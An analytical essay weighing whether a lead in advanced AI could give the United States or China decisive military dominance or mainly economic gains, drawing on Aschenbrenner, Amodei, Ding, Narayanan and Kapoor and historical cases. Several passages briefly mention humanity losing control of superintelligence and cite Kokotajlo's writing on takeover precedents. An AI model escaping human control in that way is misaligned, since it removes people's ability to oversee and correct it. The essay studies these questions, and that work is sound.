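# Whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, or whether its main effect is economic

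## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Strategists disagree about what a country would gain by building far more capable artificial intelligence than anyone else. Some think it could disarm or subdue every rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Others expect AI to raise output much as electricity did. They think the benefits would spread abroad and the leading country would gain little ability to coerce another great power. A smaller group thinks growth alone could make one country dominant, because its economy might get so far ahead that no other country could resist it. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, which worry about each other.

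The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that an actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People who want their country to race for AI often use other terms. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites "decisive economic and military advantage", used by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "robust military superiority", used by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. That seems unjustified, at least for Amodei's phrase, because a country can have robust military superiority over a rival that could still destroy its cities.

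*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making power at the top, which is the kind of world that complete domination would produce. Such a power could put down any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone has adopted and enforces on everyone else. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton, but might choose not to.

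Complete domination is hard to test for, so the blogger pimpale uses a narrower standard in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues its own development, but it does not have to govern them. pimpale also requires a plausible political will to act, because a weapon its owner would never use gives no advantage. A disease that killed 99 percent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it. This requirement has some merit, but it mixes what a state could do with what it would choose to do, and those call for different evidence.

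### A lead, an edge, a runaway economy and domination

A temporary lead is one that rivals can still close. For example, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and it kept a large lead for some years after that. Several American hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war while the lead lasted. As pimpale recounts, the idea never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower was appalled by the likely death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Soviet bombers and missiles then ended the American advantage, leaving the two countries in a standoff.

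A state with a large military edge can win battles without gaining control of its enemy. In "The free world must prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with better sensors, stealth and guided weapons destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Mateusz adds the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the stronger side failed to get the government it wanted. These cases weigh less against pimpale's standard than against Bostrom's, because choosing who rules a country is harder than destroying its army, and a state that only wanted to shut down a rival's AI projects might not need to decide who rules it.

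The term "decisive economic advantage" comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses it for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma distinguishes this from an ordinary first-mover lead, which imitation can erode, and from any intention to dominate. History has no clear example, though Britain may come closest. Its share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Britain built an empire on that wealth, but it never dictated to the other great powers, and the United States and Germany caught up.

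World domination requires more than any of these, because the dominant state has to make other countries comply without more effort or loss than it will accept. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have violently turned away every attempt at contact. They have stone-age technology, so the gap between them and industrial states is as wide as any on Earth. But Mateusz concedes that nobody has had much reason to force contact, which makes the case weak evidence of what industrial states could do, though somewhat better evidence of what they will make the effort to do.

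### Why a peer competitor is the hard case

A peer competitor of the United States has comparable economic and military resources and a nuclear force able to survive an attack. Unlike Iraq, Vietnam and Afghanistan, it could strike American cities. A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the bases and command posts that support them. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can count on a second strike that would do the other unbearable damage, so neither gains by attacking first.

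Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. pimpale lists ways an attacker might defeat that threat. It could kill the leaders who would give the order, destroy the missiles and submarines, or use missile defences or shelters to make the retaliatory strike survivable. Analysts disagree sharply about whether AI could do any of this.

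A state might gain a great deal without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. As examples, Mateusz imagines a United States that would win a war against China and its partners but with sizeable losses, and another that bargains from strength but still has to compromise.

### The kinds of AI, and how they spread

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter, which Sytsma quotes, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The economists Korinek and Suh, whom Sytsma also quotes, require AI to perform every task a human can, which includes physical jobs such as assembling missiles. The difference matters because the owner of an AI that can design a missile but not build one must still wait for factories and workers to build it. *Against racing to AGI*, a July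 2025 paper, cites the comparatively slow progress of robotics to argue that a lead in AI might not quickly produce weapons.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. One proposed way to reach it is an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. In this process, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. pimpale argues that if the explosion took hours or weeks, whoever started first would end up far beyond all rivals. pimpale thinks months or years is likelier with today's language models, in which case several projects could go through it at the same time.

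Many economists instead think of AI as a general-purpose technology. The usual example is electricity, which people use across the whole economy but which paid off only after firms had made many complementary changes, such as redesigning their factories. Writers on AI use "diffusion" to mean either a technology's spread between countries or its spread from inventors to ordinary users. Davidson's example of the first is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose makers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies. Fast copying abroad shrinks the leader's advantage, but fast adoption at home can enlarge it.

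As of late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by the evaluator METR that put the comparable figure at about 15 minutes in February 2025. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to gain influence through a role in the supply chain or by using AI across their economies. The American lead belongs to companies, so it becomes an advantage for the state only if the state can direct it. US private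 investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The chain from a lead to dominance

For AI to make one state dominant, four things have to happen. The state must get ahead in AI, stay ahead long enough to use the lead, and convert the lead into fielded weapons or wealth, and its rival must be unable to resist the result or pre-empt it by sabotage or attack. Even if each step is likely, all four together may not be. If each had a 70 percent chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. The steps are not quite independent, since a longer lead makes conversion easier and an intelligence explosion would help with several steps at once.

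Being ahead in AI can also mean different things. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as five related but distinct races, including the races to develop AGI, turn AI into military power and adopt it at scale in the economy. A country could win the first and lose the other two.

Conversion can also take different forms. Jim Mitre of RAND described two to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). A "wonder weapon" might appear suddenly, such as a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". Or the military balance might shift gradually as the United States, its allies and its rivals all adopted AGI. A brief lead might be enough for a wonder weapon, but a gradual shift would give rivals time to adapt, so the leader would need to stay ahead for much longer.

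The case for military dominance depends on every step of the argument being true. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, or only months if an intelligence explosion is rapid, because vast numbers of automated scientists would do decades of military research in a short time. He expects the resulting advantage to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. They explain that it relies on automated AI research, since once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a small gap can only widen. They add that the doctrine assumes the leader can control what it builds. People who reject that assumption but accept the rest expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state wins.

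People who think AI's main effect is economic can accept that America is ahead today. They deny that the lead will last, that it will give America a decisive strategic advantage, or both. As Sytsma describes this view, rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources, so the open question is how quickly they catch up. Theft could speed this up. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a competitor able to steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, has largely caught up, provided it has the skill to use and improve the model. On whether a lead would bring a decisive advantage, pimpale reports the objection that developing a new weapon takes power, physical experiments and time, and that the weapon may not work when soldiers first try it in the field.

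Those who think growth alone could be decisive also need the lead to last, but they differ on how it converts into a decisive advantage. In Davidson's Forethought essay, growth after AGI gets faster as an economy gets bigger, so the largest economy or trading bloc pulls away from the rest without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The argument is weakest on diffusion, which Davidson thinks a leader could hold back only with a large, coordinated effort. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, so he gives no argument about how a rival would respond. Sytsma's economic model produces either catch-up or a runaway lead, depending on the assumptions.

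Whether a state should try to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI is a separate question. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage from the claim that the United States could gain one soon enough to justify the investment. Two further claims are that American dominance would be good and that racing remains the best option after China reacts. Advocates of a race usually argue for the last claim and assume the others.

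### What "mainly economic" can mean

People who say that AI's main effect is economic may mean that the effect will be small, with some tasks automated and slightly faster growth. They may mean that the effect will be large but will spread across countries, so that the leader gains little relative to its rivals. Katzke and Futerman accept the military part of this view in *The Manhattan Trap*, saying that AI would not necessarily give its leading developer a decisive military advantage if it spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Or they may mean that one country could make large gains from AI without becoming able to coerce its rivals, because a nuclear-armed rival could still deter a much richer country.

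Different evidence bears on each claim. Weak productivity figures support the belief in small effects, at least for now, but they are almost no evidence about whether an AI-designed weapon would work. A Chinese model that matches an American one within months is evidence that AI spreads, but not that it matters little to growth. The label also covers people who expect very different economies. Amadori and colleagues group under one "replacement doctrine" those who expect partial automation and those who expect machines to take over nearly all human work, since both deny that AI will let one actor prevail militarily over all others. Davidson would agree with the second group about the size of the economic change, but disagrees with them about whether a country that had outgrown everyone else would need to fight at all.

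## The case that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive

The best-known argument that a lead in AI could bring military dominance comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), and it starts with the automation of AI research. He argues that once an AI system can do the work of AI researchers, its owner can run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He expects those copies to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, which would take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he predicts AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later.

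The owner then sets the superintelligence to work on weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the speed of progress by imagining the weapons of the twentieth century arriving in under ten years. An army that starts with horses and rifles has modern tanks a couple of years later, then supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robot factories mass-produce the new designs, perhaps making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A rival that reaches superintelligence two years late would face these forces with weapons from an earlier era.

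Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would speed up work on every kind of weapon at once, whereas a country that falls behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth can make up for it elsewhere. He therefore expects that a lead in superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many kinds of friction could slow the work down, but he thinks the leader would only need weapons a few decades better than its rival's, not "godlike" ones.

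### How a short lag becomes a large gap

Suppose China's best AI is six months behind America's and improving at the same pace. American companies then automate their research, and their progress becomes four times faster. In the next six months they make as much progress as they used to make in two years, while China reaches the point where the Americans automated. China is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap now equals two years of progress at the old pace. If China then speeds up fourfold too, the gap stays the same size.

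The size of the gap is the lag multiplied by the speed-up. The table gives it in years of progress at the old pace.

| Lag | Research 4 times faster | 10 times faster | 40 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 20 years | 80 years |

Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, draws a stronger conclusion. He says that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may find it impossible "to ever catch up" (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). He contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could close a gap in missiles by building more of them. The example of a six-month lead gives little support to the claim that a follower might never catch up. The follower reaches every milestone six months after the leader, and if progress slows,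 the gap in capability shrinks again. The example does support the idea of a period of danger, during which the leader has a capability its rival cannot yet match.

Even that much depends on several assumptions. One is that the follower learns nothing from the leader, yet Aschenbrenner himself thinks American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the automated researcher. Another is that the follower has enough chips to speed up as much as the leader did. If China only doubled its pace while America kept going at four times the old pace, the gap would grow each year by two years of progress at the old pace.

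Most importantly, the example is about progress in AI, and two years of that does not amount to two years of progress in weapons. Weapons need physical testing, so military research may speed up much less than research done on computers. Aschenbrenner's compressed century implies that military research would go more than ten times faster, but he offers that figure as a picture of the future and does not derive it.

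### How much faster AI research might go

Estimates for AI research itself are better grounded. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether an intelligence explosion would follow if AI took over all the work of improving AI while the stock of chips stayed the same. For that to happen, improvements in AI would have to speed up further research enough to outpace diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

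Whether it does depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose the amount of AI labour grows in step with software efficiency. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, every doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it runs into some limit. If *r* is 0.8, every doubling takes about 19 percent longer, and progress gradually slows. So a fairly small difference in *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

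Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider two obstacles. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power, which extra researchers do not supply. They find possible ways around both, but these are untested, since no one has yet run a fully automated laboratory on a fixed stock of chips.

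The evidence is thinner than the mathematics may suggest. Eth and Davidson and a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Those estimates come from years in which human researchers had more and more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the progress to credit to the researchers. If most of it came from computing power, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

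In the follow-up, Davidson and Houlden model the explosion using the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and the distance to the best software physically possible. They give it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These are guesses informed by a model, but they make the fourfold speed-up in the example look reasonable and a fortyfold one look far-fetched. Aschenbrenner's decade in a year is less extreme than it sounds, because it covers only algorithms, which he credits with at least half of recent progress. It equals perhaps five years or more of AI progress overall, which lies between Davidson and Houlden's two thresholds.

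Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. This is evidence that the first step, a loop of AI self-improvement, has started, but it doesn't show how far the loop will go. Mateusz points out that advocates of a race have not worked out what conditions self-improvement needs or where it would stop.

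### What the Gulf War can show

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally want three to five times the manpower of an entrenched defender. Yet 292 people died on the coalition side, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and he suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar military advantage.

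As the table shows, if military research went ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would come to 20 or 30 years of progress. At that speed, a one-year lead would give only ten years, and a six-month lead with a fourfold speed-up would give two. Armies routinely fight with equipment that is decades old, so two years would hardly matter. The comparison therefore works for a long lead combined with a very large speed-up in weapons research, but it is of little use for the short leads people usually mean when they talk about a race.

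How much technology contributed to the victory is also disputed. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's advanced weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to warn their main force of an attack. US Marines who fought in tanks of 1960s design also had very light losses. On Biddle's account, better technology is much less effective against a skilled army than against a clumsy one. A peer competitor would probably be more skilled than Iraq was.

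### Wonder weapons

A state with a lead of only a few months would not have time to rearm, so it would need another way to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves if the intelligence explosion is fast. He suggests they could hack an enemy's armed forces to shut them down, use a fairly small swarm of drones to threaten to kill every enemy leader, or design a biological weapon for which only the attacker had the cure.

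This is close to the wonder weapon that Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd warn about. Mitre asked senators to suppose that an AI company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". Such a model might allow a "splendid first cyber strike", a phrase that echoes the Cold War idea of a nuclear attack so complete that the victim could not retaliate. But the strike Mitre describes would prevent only a retaliatory cyberattack. The victim might still have its missiles and submarines, so the strike would not give the attacker a decisive advantage over a nuclear power unless it disabled those too.

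A weapon of this kind would also be hard to use for coercion. pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. A flaw in a computer network is the second kind, because a rival who learns of it can repair it. A state that had found one could not easily threaten to use it. It would have to attack, with a weapon it had never tried on the real target, against a country that might retaliate by other means. Attacking would take a lot of confidence, and a government might have a decisive weapon without ever being sure that it was decisive.

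Mitre and Predd think a wonder weapon is plausible enough to plan for, but they do not predict one. Mitre points out that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make them the centre of a fleet. This is a problem for anyone who infers dominance from being first. They can reply that adoption has mattered more because rivals have had years to adopt, and would not have years if the breakthrough were itself a weapon that worked at once.

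### Conquest without a sudden jump

pimpale thinks gradual progress makes a decisive advantage less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, had argued the opposite in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. His reasoning is much like that behind the table. If the whole world speeds up together, a lead of ordinary length contains more and more technological change, so a project can end up far ahead without ever jumping ahead. All it has to do is keep the lead it already had. This seems right as far as it goes, but gradual progress also gives rivals more time to copy, steal or sabotage, and keeping a lead is harder under those conditions.

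In a second post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo considered how large the gap would have to be. He used three conquests in which small forces beat large states:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later.
- Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, in the middle of the emperor's own army.
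- Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, the latter with roughly 1,200 men, and gave Portugal control over much of the trade of the Indian Ocean.

The Spanish and Portuguese invaders had better ships, armour and guns, but they were nowhere near as far ahead as a superintelligence would be. Kokotajlo thinks experience and cunning made up the difference. The invaders knew more about this kind of conquest than their victims did, and they were good at finding local quarrels and taking sides. The Portuguese case is important to him because disease did not help Albuquerque as it did the Spaniards.

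Historians tell these stories differently. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that the Spaniards were a small minority on their own side. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege. The Incas had just been through a civil war, yet an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The Portuguese did not conquer Asia's great land empires. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that they held ports and sea lanes largely because those empires cared little about the sea.

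Part of this helps Kokotajlo, who can reply that recruiting the Tlaxcalans was exactly the sort of cunning he had in mind. But it makes Mexico an example of a large local coalition overthrowing a hated empire, with the newcomers ending up in power. The Asian case becomes an example of a naval power with a modest lead taking what its stronger neighbours were not defending.

The comparison is even weaker for a modern peer. Atahualpa knew almost nothing about the Spaniards and walked into an ambush with lightly armed attendants. The American and Chinese governments spy on each other constantly, and each expects hostile action from the other. Unlike the Aztecs, who had no means of attacking Spain, China can attack American cities. Both countries have plenty of internal disputes, but neither looks like an empire whose subject peoples would join an invader.

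A state with a lead in AI might be able to outmaneuver its rivals diplomatically. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that gives a government better advice on diplomacy and strategy than any human could. Such an adviser might be good at splitting a rival from its allies. That would help a state gain influence over third countries, but it is difficult to see how it would make a nuclear-armed great power submit.

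### Amodei's version and Bauschard's objection

Over about two years, Amodei has made his own case for the value of a lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI and use it to gain "robust military superiority". The other half of the plan, as Mateusz recounts, was to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, with superiority serving as a means of bargaining.

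In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supposes that one country's military has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems each cleverer than leading human experts, and that no other country has anything equivalent. He compares the resulting contest to "a war between humans and mice". His main example of a weapon is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each run by its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one. He thinks such a swarm might defeat any army in the world.

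By June 2026, Amodei could cite a real system as evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview prove that AI models are now tools of "national strategic consequence". That September, he wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He has since called for slower development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

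Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts that a lead in AI would bring domination but does not show how. Amodei argues that China is authoritarian and might take the lead in AI, and so could dominate democracies. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, calls this an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. He asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and government offices. A company might release the best model in September and lose first place in October. To turn a better model into drones, a country would still have to find the minerals, make the parts, train the engineers and get the finished weapons to the battlefield.

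Bauschard would regard it as a serious strategic advantage if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure with software that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. But he objects that the claim "China has the lead" does not show whether such a gap exists.

Amodei's best reply is in his January essay, which argues that powerful AI could design drones that fly better and resist jamming, and could also help manufacture them faster. A lead in models could then become a lead in weapons through research and production, as Aschenbrenner also argues. This supplies a mechanism but doesn't show that the resulting advantage would be large enough. Amodei's comparison to humans and mice assumes a very large gap and an opponent with nothing equivalent. If China's models were three months ahead of America's, American drone designers would be using AI that was nearly as good.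 For Amodei to be right about domination, those three months would have to turn into a very large gap, which depends on the speed-up discussed above.

Bauschard also objects, less convincingly, that it is contradictory to warn that AI might escape human control and then treat it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. But Amodei allows for both possibilities in the sentence about a Chinese lead that Bauschard quotes. He writes that the Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that they could dominate democracies even if they kept control.

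Bauschard's point about factories may also help Amodei's argument more than it hurts it. If a country needs factories to turn a lead in AI into military power, the same lead is worth more to the country that can build faster. Aschenbrenner notes that over a decade China added about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity hardly grew. A one-year Chinese lead could therefore endanger America more than a one-year American lead would endanger China. That makes Amodei's worry about falling behind easier to defend than the hope, more common among advocates of a race, that America could use an equal lead to dominate China.

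## The case that AI's main effect is economic and spreads across countries

People who think AI's main effect will be economic get their best historical argument from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread new technologies widely through their own economies, and that who invented them mattered much less. If AI works the same way, a country could build AGI first and still gain less from it than a rival that used it better.

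### How earlier technologies changed the balance of power

Ding's account of rising powers concentrates on general-purpose technologies, whereas many others concentrate on new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and expect a country that dominates them to grow rich on its monopoly. The complementary changes that a general-purpose technology needs take decades, and by the time the large gains arrive, the country that invented it has long since lost its head start. Countries then differ in how quickly thousands of ordinary firms learn to use the technology. Ding thinks this depends mainly on schools, colleges and other institutions that give large numbers of people useful engineering skills, because a few brilliant scientists can't make up for a shortage of competent engineers.

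One of his cases is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. Germany was stronger in science. German scientists won ten Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry from 1901 to 1914, while Americans won two, and by 1913 German firms made well over three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes. America was better at using machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. In the first half of the nineteenth century, government armouries had developed the method to make guns. Sewing machine makers adopted it, followed by bicycle and car makers. These industries all used similar lathes and milling machines, so mechanics could take their skills from one to the next.

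American institutions helped this along. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering as well as farming. Mechanical engineers founded a national society in 1880, and the profession agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. The gains took decades to arrive. Henry Ford introduced his moving assembly line in 1913, more than 80 years after the first armouries made interchangeable rifles. The line cut the time to assemble a car chassis from over 12 hours to about an hour and a half. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, American output per person was 23 percent below Britain's in 1870 and 8 percent above it in 1913, when Germany's was still 31 percent below America's.

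Ding's explanation fits these facts, but so do others. The United States had more land and raw materials than Germany, and a huge home market that made mass production worthwhile. Japan in the 1980s is a better test in one respect, because it led in memory chips, consumer electronics and other industries that people thought would decide the future. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake them, but American firms made better use of computers across the economy, and Japan fell back. America was again the larger country, so a few industrial revolutions can't show how much of the result came from engineering skills and how much from size.

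Even if Ding is entirely right, his theory explains how one great power overtakes another economically, which falls far short of domination. Germany had about two-thirds of America's output per person in 1914, and it still fought Britain, France and Russia for years. Today's leader could also still gain under the theory. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China because it is more likely to spread AI skills throughout its economy.

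### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the same reasoning to military strength, with electricity as their example. They predict that a general-purpose technology will improve armed forces through many separate uses and, indirectly, by making industry more productive. They expect most of the benefit to take decades to appear.

Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, radios, motors for submarines and better control of guns. No single use transformed war, although many people had expected one to. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill a whole army at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who spent his career electrifying the fleet, said in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of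 a German death ray, consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt, who told it that using radio to detect things was more promising than using it to destroy them.

These mistakes are only a modest reason to distrust lists of AI wonder weapons, because writers also imagined atomic bombs decades before physicists built them in 1945.

Electricity affected military power indirectly, through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Cheap electricity made mass production possible, and factories used it to make weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the Second World War, American factories made more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

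Both effects were slow. Ding and Dafoe give these dates for some early military uses:

| Use of electricity | First military use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | early 1870s | 1914, on about half the battle fleet |
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916 to 1918 | 1938, in Germany |

Training was one cause of delay, since every ship and regiment needed people who understood the equipment. Another was that radio let officials on land command ships at sea. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because captains did not want to take those orders.

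Some scholars agree with Ding and Dafoe that AI is a general-purpose technology but think it will narrow the gap between armies. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for example, has suggested that algorithms developed by private companies could spread quickly to armed forces everywhere. Ding and Dafoe, comparing AI to electricity, reply that an army can buy a dynamo but needs a strong electrical industry to electrify its forces.

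Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain with Russia. Russia adopted some military uses of electricity early, including jamming enemy radio in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply bad at all new technology, they also look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign ones. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines too.

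If Ding and Dafoe are right, AI will help the armies of countries with large civilian AI industries and leave others further behind, rather than make all armies equal. This still supports the argument about a peer competitor, because America and China both have such an industry.

Their timetable is harder to defend. They count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that, if AI follows electricity's schedule, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. Vicenzino (2026), in *In the AI era, US-China competition hinges on who can adapt faster*, writes that breakthroughs now spread over years rather than decades, though he offers no measurements. He also thinks the advantage goes to whichever country adapts best, so a faster schedule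 would still be compatible with much of Ding's theory.

### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that by "normal" they meant AI belonged with electricity, the car and the internet, not that it was boring or unimportant.

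*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its use in products, and both from adoption. In a talk on the paper, Narayanan divides adoption further, into the first people to use a product and the slower adaptation of everyone else. With language models, the method is the model itself and a typical product is a code editor built on it. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation might eventually mean that people have software made for them personally, which would require companies to change how they build and sell it.

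Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough to be sold for it. If an AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37 percent of the time. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan, proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

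Once a product works, people still have to learn to use it. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. OpenAI then made the choice automatic, and use rose sharply. This supports their point about the gap between a model and a good product, but it shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle with one update.

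Organisations and laws change more slowly than individual habits, and one person usually can't change them. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

Because the stages follow one another, speeding up the first may not shorten the whole process much. Suppose a new capability takes two years to invent, two years to turn into a product, four years for users to learn and twelve years for organisations and laws to adapt to. That is 20 years in total. If AI researchers became so fast that invention took no time, the process would still take 18. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss an intelligence explosion because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

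In a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they still thought researchers were nowhere close to that. A year later, Amodei reported that AI had sped up the development of its successors. By their own standard, the thesis is now more likely to be wrong than when they wrote it. But refuting it would take rapid change in factories and armies, not just faster progress inside AI laboratories.

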